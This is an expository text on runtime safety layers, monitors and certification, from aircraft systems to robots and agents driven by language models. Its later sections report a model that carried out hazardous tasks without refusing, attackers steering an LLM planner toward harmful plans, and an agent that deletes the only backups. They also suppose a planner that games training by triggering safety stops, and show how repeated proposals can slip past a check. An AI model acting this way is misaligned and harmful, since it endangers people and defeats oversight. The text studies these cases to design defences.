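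Sensors need a similar check. With two sensors, the layer can detect a disagreement but can't identify the correct one, so it has to switch off or go to a safe state. Switching off is reasonable for MCAS, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A layer that has to keep working needs at least three sensors. Taking the middle of three readings excludes any single wrong value, whenever it arrives, but the result can still be wrong if two sensors have the same fault. A tester should therefore feed in frozen values, drifting values and repeated spikes at every interval, as well as a single false reading.

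Designers should set a limit on the layer's authority by comparing its total possible effect with what the operator can undo. Boeing limited each MCAS activation to 2.5 degrees, but this didn't cap the total because MCAS could activate repeatedly. Limiting repeats solves this problem but can leave the machine unprotected when a real hazard occurs later. Boeing's revised rule addresses this by letting MCAS act again only after the angle of attack has returned to normal and then risen.

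Some layers, such as the F-16's ground collision system, cannot be weaker than the operator. Designers can still restrict when such a layer acts and how long it keeps control.

When many machines carry the same layer, testing one is not enough. A single solar plant that disconnects at high voltage is probably harmless, so a cascade of disconnections appears only in a simulation with hundreds of plants on the same grid. Likewise, a warehouse manager should check where fifty robots would stop if they all lost their radio signal at once, and whether they would block a fire exit.

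### A cut-out that people can reach

If a layer can do harm, somebody may need to stop it quickly. But a switch that makes the layer easy to stop also makes it easy to bypass. The locks and coded switches on factory machines are meant to prevent such bypassing.

At Chernobyl, operators could bypass some automatic shutdowns by connecting wires between accessible terminals. The IAEA reports that a two-key system later replaced this arrangement. The 737 MAX had the opposite problem, because its pilots had to stop MCAS within seconds and a two-key system would have been useless. The switches for stopping MCAS were within reach, but the first crew did not know what was moving the tail. The switches also turned off too much. On earlier 737s, one switch turned off automatic tail movements and left the pilots' own electric control working. On the MAX, either switch turned off both, which left the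 Ethiopian crew with only the hand wheel to move the tail.

How easy the cut-out should be to use depends on how quickly the layer can do harm and on what happens without it. When a saw's guard stops the saw unnecessarily, the stop only wastes time, so the guard should be hard to defeat. An aircraft layer that can push the nose down near the ground needs a cut-out that works with one movement, turns off only the layer, and shows clearly that it is off. The crew also needs a signal whenever the layer is acting, because they can't decide to turn it off if they don't know it is acting.

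A switch that turns the protection off only while somebody holds it reduces the conflict. An F-16 pilot can interrupt an automatic recovery this way, but a pilot who has passed out cannot hold the switch, so the protection stays on. It is also much harder to leave the protection off by habit than with a switch that stays in position, although some factory workers have taped hold-down switches in place.

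## Testing the layer and estimating how often it fails

A safety layer that does no harm itself still has to work when a real hazard appears, perhaps once in several years. Its builder has to show four things:

1. The trigger fires before the machine reaches a state from which the fallback controller could not recover.
2. The fallback controller reaches the safe state from every state in which it may take over.
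3. The switch happens in time, even with the slowest sensor reading and a busy processor.
4. The primary controller can't prevent any of this, whether it crashes, sends extreme commands or floods a shared network with messages.

A layer can pass all four tests when new and fail later because a relay sticks, so the builder also needs to estimate how often the layer's parts fail.

### Integrity levels

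Two international standards grade safety layers partly by their rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the machine unprotected. IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, has four *safety integrity levels* (SIL). ISO 13849, which covers machinery, has five *performance levels* (PL).

| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | PL a |
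| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | None |

If a layer has to act no more than about once a year, IEC 61508 instead rates it by the chance that it fails when needed. The range is 1 to 10 percent for SIL 1, and both limits fall by a factor of ten with each higher level, down to 0.001 to 0.01 percent for SIL 4.

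The two measures suit different machines. A robot that brakes for people ten times an hour will probably meet a hazard within minutes of its layer failing, so a yearly inspection comes far too late and the hourly rate is the relevant measure. The overspeed cut-out on a turbine may go unused for years, so regular tests can find a fault before the cut-out is needed.

Both standards require developers to follow rules for hardware design and software development as well as meet the numerical targets, because a programming error is present from the first day rather than appearing at random like a broken wire.

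### Two channels and a shared cause

Suppose a layer has one channel, made up of a sensor, a logic unit and a brake. It develops undetected dangerous failures at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour and gets a full test once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours. The chance that it has failed rises from zero just after a test to λT, or 0.88 percent, just before the next. The average is λT/2, so the layer fails on about 0.44 percent of demands.

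Now add a second channel that can also stop the machine alone. If the two fail independently, the average chance that both have failed is (λT)²/3, or about 0.003 percent. (This is higher than the square of 0.44 percent, because both channels are most likely to have failed at the same time, just before a test.)

But suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. That cause adds 0.05 × λT/2, or about 0.022 percent. The total is about 0.024 percent, and nine-tenths of it comes from the shared cause. On these figures the pair falls in the SIL 3 band, although independent channels would reach SIL 4. A third identical channel would hardly help if the same cause disabled it too.

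Typical shared causes are:

- **Power.** A dip in one supply resets both channels.
- **Clock.** Both channels take their timing from one oscillator. If it runs slow, they respond late together, and comparing them reveals nothing.
- **Sensor.** Mud covers the one lidar that both channels use.
- **Software library.** Both channels call the same faulty function.
- **Calibration.** A technician sets both sensors with the same inaccurate gauge.

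*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an AI company, cites operating experience with digital nuclear controls in which the main concern about channels failing together was software faults shared by identical copies. The established defence is to design the channels differently from one another.

The 5 percent figure for shared failures is an assumption. Engineers usually estimate it from a checklist of precautions because shared failures are too rare to measure directly. At 1 percent, the pair would fail on about 0.007 percent of demands, and at 10 percent, on about 0.046 percent. If the yearly test always misses one kind of fault that accounts for a tenth of the failures, those faults accumulate, and over ten years the single channel would fail on an average of 0.83 percent of demands, nearly twice the original figure.

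### How many tests are enough

If a layer fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, that chance drops below 5 percent at 2,995 tests. A builder therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the layer fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If one test fails, the builder needs about 4,700 tests in all for the same claim. To claim a rate below one in a billion, the builder would need about three billion tests without a failure.

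The tests also have to resemble real demands. Driving a robot at the same cardboard box 3,000 times shows little more about how often the layer will fail in use than driving at it once.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes using Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its true value, to calculate how many tests are needed to show a failure rate below one in a billion with 99 percent confidence. The inequality is a poor choice for rare failures because it requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests even if every test succeeds, while the formula above requires 4.6 billion. The paper's more useful suggestion is an onboard monitor that triggers the fallback when conditions, such as the weather, leave the range that the tests covered.

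### Injecting faults and choosing scenarios

Waiting for parts to fail would take too long, so testers cause faults deliberately. In *fault injection*, they cut a sensor cable, freeze a reading, delay a message or lower the supply voltage, then record whether the machine reaches its safe state and how quickly. The results also indicate what share of faults the layer's self-checks catch. If dangerous failures occur at 10⁻⁵ per hour and the checks catch 90 percent, the undetected rate is the 10⁻⁶ per hour in the example. To test whether the layer works independently of the primary controller, testers can crash that controller or make it use all the processor time it can get.

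*Scenario testing* varies the hazard the layer faces. Most randomly chosen scenarios are easy, so testers concentrate on hard ones, such as a person stepping out at the robot's minimum stopping distance. This finds more faults per test but doesn't directly give a failure rate, which requires a representative sample of the real situations in which the layer has to act.

A simulated sample can be misleading because it doesn't reveal errors in the simulation itself. The delivery robot tested by Jäger and colleagues had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, which by the formula above supports a failure rate below 0.3 percent. Yet the real robot went far outside its limit until its layer predicted further ahead.

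*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI models to help write test scenarios from formal requirements, with independent checks on their output. Test results would then help set the monitor's thresholds. This is a research agenda, so it is not yet known whether the scenarios would expose errors that human testers miss.

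### What a proof found in ACAS X

A mathematical proof can cover every case in a model, including cases that no tester would think of. Researchers have applied this method to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system the FAA developed for aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to change height, for example by climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It chooses the advice from a huge table of precomputed scores. The system is designed to prevent near collisions, in which the other aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

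Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, considered the table too large to verify directly. They worked in three steps:

1. They derived a formula for the positions and speeds from which a given piece of advice, if the pilot follows it, always prevents a near collision.
2. They proved the formula correct with KeYmaera, a program for checking proofs about moving systems.
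3. They compared the formula with the advice in the table.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing at 1,000 feet per second. One pilot takes 5 seconds to react to advice to climb, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of g. The aircraft reaches a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute in 3.1 seconds and holds it, gaining 100 feet within 5.6 seconds of starting to climb. The advice therefore has to come at least 10.6 seconds before the horizontal distance shrinks to 500 feet, when the aircraft are still about 11,000 feet apart. The real formula is stricter because it allows for a pilot who moves the wrong way before reacting.

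*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal, Kouskoulas and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger comparison of the table's advice against the formula. The table stores scores for 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advice, and checking them took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. In about 15 billion of the roughly 196 billion combinations with no earlier warning in force, the table's advice failed the formula when other advice would have passed.

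Most of these cases were less serious than they sound, because ACAS X often gives mild advice first and strengthens it later, which the formula did not allow for. When the researchers accounted for later advice, between 32 million and 899 million cases remained, depending on the assumed pilot behaviour. Some of those may also be harmless, because the formula is conservative.

One case from the earlier check shows a real problem. An aircraft was climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards another that was 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They were 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second. If both had carried on, they would have passed with about 560 feet of vertical separation. The table's advice was "do not climb". If the pilot had levelled off at a quarter of g and received no further advice, the separation would have been about 30 feet. The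 system's developers had found the same behaviour through simulation and were already correcting it.

As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison tested only the table. It covered the stored points but not the values that ACAS X calculates between them, and it assumed perfect measurements. The proof also assumed that the other aircraft flew straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed that last assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may manoeuvre, within a limit on its acceleration. The proof needs this limit because a much more agile aircraft could always force a collision.

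All of this work assumes that the pilot follows the advice. In 2002, two aircraft carrying the older system, TCAS, collided over Überlingen, Germany. One crew had followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's advice to climb. A proof about a layer that only gives advice therefore doesn't establish that the layer is independent of the primary controller, which is the fourth item on the builder's list.

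The software also has to implement the formula correctly. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool for monitors written in a specification language called Copilot. It proves that the compiled program gives the same outputs as the specification for any series of inputs. The proof will still succeed if an engineer specifies a separation of 100 feet where the aircraft needs 100 metres, so somebody has to check the specification separately.

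### What the certification guidance requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) is written mainly for unmanned aircraft. It lets a designer place a monitor and a fallback controller around a function that nobody has verified to aviation standards. The designer has to identify the states in which the monitor can detect trouble and the states in which the fallback can deal with it, and may operate the aircraft only where the two overlap. If a drone's monitor works in winds of up to 15 metres per second but its fallback only up to 10, the layer covers flight only up to 10. The designer also has to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and to detect failures in the layer's parts.

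Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the parts of a safety layer, even a simple one, need the same level of assurance that the primary function would have needed without the layer. If a faulty autopilot could cause a catastrophe, engineers have to develop the monitor and fallback to the strictest level. This still takes less effort than developing the autopilot to that level, because the monitor and fallback are smaller.

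EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 that would apply the first to particular fields of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The agency says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the framework will at first limit how critical an AI system's role may be and exclude continuous learning from safety-related systems. By contrast, one of the examples written for F3269 is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with a monitor around it and a pilot as a second backup. The two approaches conflict only if an autopilot still counts as safety-related when a verified layer can overrule it.

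For cars, the main standard is ISO 26262, which grades requirements from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. It lets engineers divide a requirement between independent parts. They can assign the whole of an ASIL D requirement to a simple braking monitor and develop the planner above it under ordinary quality management, provided that the planner cannot interfere with the monitor. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera failing to detect a pedestrian in low sun. A monitor over a learned planner needs to satisfy both standards.

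### How much credit the primary controller deserves

One view is that the safety case should give the primary controller no credit. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, as long as the architecture keeps that behavior from affecting safety. Updating the primary controller then cannot invalidate the safety case.

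By contrast, Nagarajan and colleagues draw on earlier research on autopilots to argue that engineers need not treat the primary controller as a complete black box and can take partial credit for checks they have already made. F3269 also recommends against using a safety layer to make up for a badly designed primary function. EASA wants assurance effort to match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system, which is compatible with either view.

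The arithmetic supports giving the layer some credit. Suppose tests support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands for the layer. If the planner needs rescuing once an hour, the machine will have an accident about every 1,000 hours. If the planner needs rescuing once in 10,000 hours, accidents will be about ten million hours apart. That lower demand rate is fairly easy to establish, since 30,000 hours without an intervention support it with 95 percent confidence. Thirty robots running day and night would log those hours in six weeks. Meeting aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours with the same layer would require a primary controller that needs rescuing no more than once in a million hours.

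Multiplying the demand rate by the layer's failure rate is valid only if the failure rate was estimated from the kinds of demand that the planner creates. If the planner makes most of its mistakes in fog, and fog also blinds the layer's lidar, a failure rate measured in clear weather will be far too low. The demand rate can also change with every software update. The rate used in the safety case is therefore easiest to defend if the operator has measured it in the conditions of use, measures it again after each update, and keeps monitoring it in service. If the layer intervenes more often than the safety case assumed, the operator should restrict the machine or withdraw it, even if the layer has so far caught every mistake.

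## Judging what the layer can and cannot bound

A safety layer can pass all its tests and still leave people exposed to harms it cannot detect. Suppose a household robot that fetches things for an elderly man has a safety layer that cuts the motors if the grip force exceeds 140 newtons. The robot gently hands him his wife's heart tablets. The layer has worked as designed, and a better force sensor would not have helped. To judge such a layer, an engineer has to know which harms it can rule out no matter what the planner does.

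### Safety and liveness properties

In 1977, Leslie Lamport distinguished *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider formally defined liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985), shortly after safety had been formally defined. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it.

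A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. "The grip force never exceeds 140 newtons" is a safety property, because a reading of 150 breaks it permanently. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite beginning of a run. "The man eventually gets his tablets" is a liveness property, because the robot could still bring them however long it has taken so far.

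Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the robot brings the tablets without ever squeezing too hard" combines a liveness property (it brings the tablets) with a safety property (it never squeezes too hard). An engineer can therefore split a requirement into these two parts and ask which one the layer enforces.

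Safety in this technical sense differs from everyday safety. Tablets that arrive a week late still satisfy the requirement that the man eventually gets them, although the delay may kill him. The requirement that he gets them by nine o'clock is a safety property, because at nine it is clear whether the robot has broken it.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a system's steps and halt it when the next one would break a rule. Such a monitor observes only the present run and can't use information about the future. It has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, and it can't allow a violation even if later steps might repair it. Schneider showed that any rule enforceable in this way is a safety property. For example, halting a robot can keep it from squeezing an object too hard, but can't ensure that it delivers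 the object.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. It cannot enforce the nine o'clock deadline, for example, because the deadline will still pass if it stops the robot. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource for more than a set number of seconds.

Other rules concern how different possible runs compare. Suppose the robot's behaviour must not reveal whether the family is at home. Whether opening the curtains on Tuesday reveals this depends on whether the robot would also have opened them in an empty house. A monitor that observes only Tuesday's run can't determine that, but it could enforce a stricter rule, such as opening the curtains at eight every day.

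Monitors that can change a system's actions can enforce more policies. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker consider one that holds actions back and releases them later. Suppose a program must eventually record an audit of whatever it does. The monitor stores each action while the program continues as if the action had been carried out, then releases the whole series once the audit step arrives. If the audit never comes, none of the actions takes effect. They proved that monitors of this kind can enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties.

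The method fails when the system needs a real response before it can continue. A monitor can't hold back an email and report it as sent, because it can't supply the real reply. It also can't falsely report that a robot has picked up a cup, because the next camera image will show the cup still on the table. But a monitor can hold back a written plan until it has checked every step, and several newer safety layers for robots work this way.

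### Four conditions for a bound

If a limit is to hold whatever the primary controller does, sensors must be able to measure the harm, a safe action must always remain, and the layer must have enough authority to carry that action out. There must also be no bypass. In Schneider's terms, every relevant step has to reach the monitor, and the system it watches must be unable to alter it. The household robot meets these conditions for grip force far more easily than for medicine:

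| Condition | Limiting the grip force | Giving the right medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors can measure the harm | Yes | Not with a force sensor. The harm depends on the tablet, the man and what he has already taken |
| A safe action always remains | Usually, although letting go is dangerous if the robot is holding the man up | No, because withholding a tablet can also harm him |
| The layer has enough authority | Yes, if it can cut the power before the force builds up | Only until he swallows the tablet |
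| There is no bypass | Yes, if every motor command goes through the layer | No, because the robot can tell him which tablets to take |

An engineer can improve the right-hand column by changing the house. A locked dispenser could read the code on each packet and release only the prescribed dose at the prescribed time. This would bound what the dispenser releases, much as weak motors bound how hard an arm can squeeze. The man could still swallow the wrong drug or dose, because the prescription may be wrong or there may be old bottles in the bathroom.

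The robot's voice is easy to overlook because people don't usually think of a loudspeaker as dangerous. Schneider gives a similar warning about a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if its author has found every way the program can send a message, and some of these may be deep inside the system.

### Checking proposals one at a time

Many newer planners propose an action, and if a check rejects it, they propose another. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft preprint, show how this can defeat a check that seems reliable. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad actions and the planner has only bad ones to offer. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of n proposals is

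1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 40 percent after 10 proposals and 92 percent after 50. The planner need not intend any harm, because retrying is enough.

The risk from retrying depends on how the check's errors are related. If the check always makes the same mistake about similar actions, the risk stays at 5 percent however many times the planner retries. In the worst case, the risks add up to 50 percent after 10 proposals and 100 percent after 20. Retrying matters much less if the planner also proposes good actions. If half its proposals are good and the check accepts 90 percent of those, only about 5 percent of the accepted actions are bad.

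Wan and colleagues' remedy is to compute the whole set of permitted actions before looking at any proposal, and to limit the chance that this set contains a bad one. The robot arm, for example, could safely move at up to 0.59 metres per second when a person was a metre away. If its layer establishes with 95 percent confidence that the nearest person is at least a metre away, it permits every speed up to 0.59 metres per second and none above. The risk at that moment is then at most 5 percent, whether the planner tries fifty speeds or a thousand, because the layer can fail only if the person is closer than a metre.

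Their first theorem proves that nothing weaker will do. If the permitted set contains a bad action, some planner could choose it, so the worst planner's chance of carrying out a bad proposal equals the chance that the set contains one. Over a whole run, the probability of breaking the limit is at most

Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the chance that the machine's true state ever falls outside the layer's estimated range. Σε is the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the layer miscalculates the permitted set. That chance is zero if the calculation follows fixed rules correctly. η covers errors in the original safety case, such as a fallback controller that doesn't work. If Γ and η are each 0.1 percent and the calculation is correct, the bound is 0.2 percent for any planner, even one an attacker replaces partway through. A bad planner makes the robot stop more often but doesn't raise the bound.

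The layer must estimate the range carefully. If it measures 13 independent quantities and each measurement has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 51 percent. Nothing the planner reports may enlarge the permitted set. The planner can safely add a warning that the man is allergic to a tablet, because that can only shrink the set. But a rule that skipped the check whenever the planner reported high confidence would let the planner bypass the layer.

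### When two situations look alike

Wan and colleagues' second theorem concerns what the layer can't observe. Suppose the man's blood pressure tablets and his wife's sleeping tablets are both small and white. The layer should approve one and refuse the other, but it has only a camera to tell them apart.

Let δ measure how well the camera's data distinguish the two tablets, from 0 if the data are identical to 1 if they always differ. If the layer approves the right tablet with probability p, it must approve the wrong one with probability of at least p − δ, because the data can't change its decision by more than that. If the layer may approve the wrong tablet with probability of at most r, then

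p ≤ r + δ

With r at 1 percent, the limits are:

| How well the data distinguish the tablets (δ) | Largest share of right tablets the layer can approve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 91% |
| 0.99 or more | 100% |

With a δ of 0.1, the layer has to refuse the right tablet at least 89 percent of the time, which makes the robot nearly useless. No program using the same data can avoid this limit.

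Better data, such as a code on the packet, might raise δ to almost 1. The designer can also rule out the dangerous case by keeping the wife's tablets in a locked cupboard. Or the robot can do something that is right in both cases, such as taking the unopened packet to a nurse who can read the label. If nothing is right in both cases, the fallback has to take over, perhaps by calling the nurse.

Both proofs are short, and the second needs only a few lines of probability. But the preprint reports no experiments and does not say how to calculate the permitted actions for a real machine. It also assumes that every action passes through a single gate. A household robot that can move, speak and send messages has several channels, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to redo their accounting if the channels had separate gates.

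### Permitted steps, omissions and provoked stops

A series of harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. Two painkiller tablets may be a safe dose, and eight the safe maximum for a day. A layer that checks each handover separately would let the robot give the man two tablets every hour. To prevent this, the layer needs to keep a count of the tablets handed over in the past 24 hours. Enforcing Schneider's rule about files and messages likewise requires storing only one fact, whether the program has read a file.

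A simple layer can enforce rules about sequences of actions, provided that somebody has thought of those sequences. Anticipating them gets harder as the robot's abilities grow. A robot that can handle 100 household objects can combine them in 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and nobody will write a rule for each. The layer's record of past actions also has to match reality. If a robot counts the painkillers it gives a man, and his wife gives him some too, the robot's count will be too low.

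Harms of omission are harder to bound. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, concluded that a small, trusted component can guarantee that certain "faults of commission" will not occur. Such a component can prevent the robot from crushing the man's hand, but a robot that stands motionless while he lies on the floor satisfies every limit on force. Schneider describes a similar gap in a rule that forbids a seller from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid, since a seller who stops working altogether never breaks it.

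A layer that can initiate actions can cover some omissions. It could ring a nurse if the dispenser is still full at ten to nine, or ring a relative if it detects a fall. Such a layer is still simple, but one that had to help the man up would need nearly all the abilities of the robot's primary controller and would be just as hard to verify.

People may also trigger the layer on purpose. In the cafeteria experiment, a curious diner kept stepping in front of the robot to see what it would do. If somebody blocks a delivery robot for five seconds every minute and the robot waits another 20 seconds before restarting, it loses 42 percent of its working time. A learned planner might even start triggering stops itself if interrupted tasks counted as finished during training. Wan and colleagues' bound would still hold, because it applies even to a planner that knows exactly how the layer works. But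 it covers only the stated limit, and a stopped robot can do other harm, such as by blocking a doorway.

After several stops, it is better to shorten the restart delay, alert a member of staff and count interrupted tasks as failures than to turn the protection off, since the next person in the way may be a child.

### Gates for robots that follow language models

Some robots now take their plans from a large language model. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm and gave it three hazardous household tasks, such as putting a knife in a basket of toys. The model never refused. It attempted the task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. A force limit would not have helped, because a knife in a toy basket is dangerous however gently the arm puts it there.

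Grover then tested a simple check. Before the arm moves, the program shows the model the same camera images and asks whether it would carry out the instruction. This check would have stopped all 15 hazardous trials and none of the 15 harmless ones. The model apparently had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it while choosing movements. With 15 successes in 15 independent trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18 percent, and three tasks are too few to represent a household. Grover also chose hazards that are common knowledge, so the test doesn't show whether the check would work for two similar tablets.

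Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe a more elaborate layer called RoboGuard. It works in four steps:

1. The designer writes general rules in ordinary language, such as "do not harm humans".
2. A second language model, which never receives the user's instructions, applies these rules to the robot's current map. It might conclude that the robot must not enter a particular area, and it writes this as a logical formula.
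3. A conventional program checks the planner's whole plan against the formulas, one step at a time.
4. If the plan satisfies them, the robot carries it out. Otherwise RoboGuard replaces it with one that does.

RoboGuard was tested in simulation and on a wheeled robot whose planner used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Attackers tried to make the planner produce harmful plans. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3 percent to under 2.5 percent, without reducing performance on safe plans.

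Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the conventional program always returns a plan that satisfies the formulas, but they state that this makes the robot safe only if the formulas match what the designer meant. Since the program's part is proven, the remaining unsafe plans presumably come from missing or mistaken formulas. RoboGuard does follow Wan and colleagues' advice in one important respect, because it decides what is permitted without consulting the proposed plan. Retrying therefore can't get a bad plan through if the formulas are right, though a bad plan may pass on the first try if the second model has overlooked a hazard.

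*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) adds a gate, SafeGate, before planning. SafeGate analyses the hazards of the requested task and uses fixed rules to decide whether to authorise it. For an authorised task, it generates a formal contract, checks the plan against it with a theorem prover, and keeps monitoring while the robot works. The tests included 30 simulated household scenarios and a physical robot.

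### Gates for missions and cloud computers

A vehicle can also ruin its mission without coming near a collision. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty commands that made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its fuel budget. Their layer predicts a few steps ahead and rejects a command if the car could then no longer complete its mission. They ran each system 108 times:

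| System | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs entering a restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex layer checking only driving safety | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Layer that also checks the mission | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex layer worked as designed, but it could not account for the checkpoints, restricted areas or fuel budget because nobody had given it that information. Once these are specified as places and quantities, a fairly simple program can check them. Tsai and Hariri's program took less than a tenth of a millisecond per step.

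The mission layer also wrongly rejected 8 percent of feasible commands when it predicted four steps ahead. That estimate is rough, because the success rates in this test are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six runs. In all 30 of the failed missions that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had taken over, but it could only slow the car and keep it in its lane. That is often enough to avoid a crash, but it doesn't get the car to a checkpoint.

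Language models also run as *agents* that manage computer systems, where they can do harm by issuing commands. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space. It misunderstands the word "active" on a folder of backups and deletes the only copies the company could use to restore its database. Ordinary access controls allow this because the agent has permission to delete files and the command is correctly written.

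Their remedy is a panel of language models that can read the system but not change it. Each model examines the proposed change and the evidence for it, then votes. A separate gate carries out the change only if enough suitable models approve it, and some models can veto it. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios. In the held-out trials, a single model approved 18.5 percent of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3 percent. The panel typically added 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk of the change.

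As with duplicate sensor channels, the improvement depends on the models not making the same errors, so He and Yu require models from different families and estimate how often their errors coincide. But different families are trained on much of the same text, so some shared errors probably remain.

The published rates also leave out ambiguous scenarios, which makes scoring easier because nobody can say whether approving an ambiguous change was a mistake. But Wan and colleagues' second theorem suggests that ambiguous cases are where a gate must either approve harmful changes or refuse useful ones. The 0.3 percent is therefore good evidence about clear cases but weak evidence about the hardest ones.

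### Is a layer that judges meaning still simple?

RoboGuard's checking program is about ten lines long in outline, and engineers can prove it correct. The language model that writes its formulas is too complex for such a proof, so engineers can only test it, and they have to repeat the tests whenever they replace the model. Only part of RoboGuard is therefore a small, checkable layer.

Even rules that look purely physical can depend on a judgement. *CT-SAFR* (2026) describes a rule-based check beneath a language-model planner. The robot must stay 1.5 metres from an active worker but only 0.8 metres from a stationary one. Measuring the distance is simple, but the system also has to classify each worker as active or stationary. A stationary worker who starts walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers the 0.7-metre difference in 0.44 seconds, so the classification has to be fast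 as well as correct. Requiring 1.5 metres from every worker would be less convenient but would remove the layer's need for this judgement.

Using the same model as planner and judge creates a common-cause failure. Grosvenor and colleagues warn that a learned model's confidence can't serve as an independent check, because it shares all of that model's blind spots. Grover's results show that asking the same model again can still catch many errors. Both can be right, since the arm's mistakes came from a failure to apply knowledge the model had. Asking again would not help with a hazard the model doesn't recognise.

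A gate that evaluates meaning is also too slow to replace a reflex. He and Yu's panel needs 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, and an arm moving at 1 metre per second would travel 1.45 to 4.12 metres in that time. Such a gate belongs above the physical layer, where it can check a plan before the robot starts. It should be able to add prohibitions to those of the physical layer, but never relax a force or speed limit. Schneider shows that monitors which can only halt a system can be combined in this way, because together they enforce all their rules.

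### Separating safety from capability

The main argument for a separate layer is still that engineers can replace the planner and keep the same verified brake. *A Safety Kernel Architecture* makes a similar case for safety-critical software in general, and Wan and colleagues formalize the argument in their first theorem. Grosvenor and colleagues go further and argue that language models should not automate consequential safety decisions. In their system, learned models propose actions, fixed rules check them, and validated physical calculations determine the decision. They sell systems of this kind, but their reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

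But a separate layer usually has less information than the planner. Suppose the man's doctor calls to change his prescription, and the robot hears the call. The planner now has the right information, but the dispenser still follows the old prescription. If the planner can change the dispenser's settings, the dispenser no longer limits the doses the planner can give. If it can't, the man gets the wrong dose until somebody else updates the settings. It is probably best to let the planner delay a dose and call the doctor, but not increase the dose.

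The layer also covers a smaller share of the danger as the robot becomes more capable. Suppose a simple fetching robot would cause ten injuries a year across all its users, nine of them from gripping too hard. A perfect force limit would prevent 90 percent of them. If a later model can also cook, give advice and order medicine, and these abilities cause another 20 injuries a year, the same limit would prevent only 30 percent. The guarantee is as strong as before, but buyers who rely on it are much less safe, because the injuries it doesn't prevent have risen from one a year to 21.

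The alternative is to make the planner itself safer. *SLoSa* (2026) trains a small language model to write robot plans that respect formal safety constraints. A program checks complete plans against these constraints, and the results help select training examples and reward the model. With a planner trained this way, a safety layer should have to intervene less often. The planner can also find a safe way to finish the task where a separate layer might only stop the robot. But training doesn't rule out unsafe plans, so the robot still needs a check while it runs.

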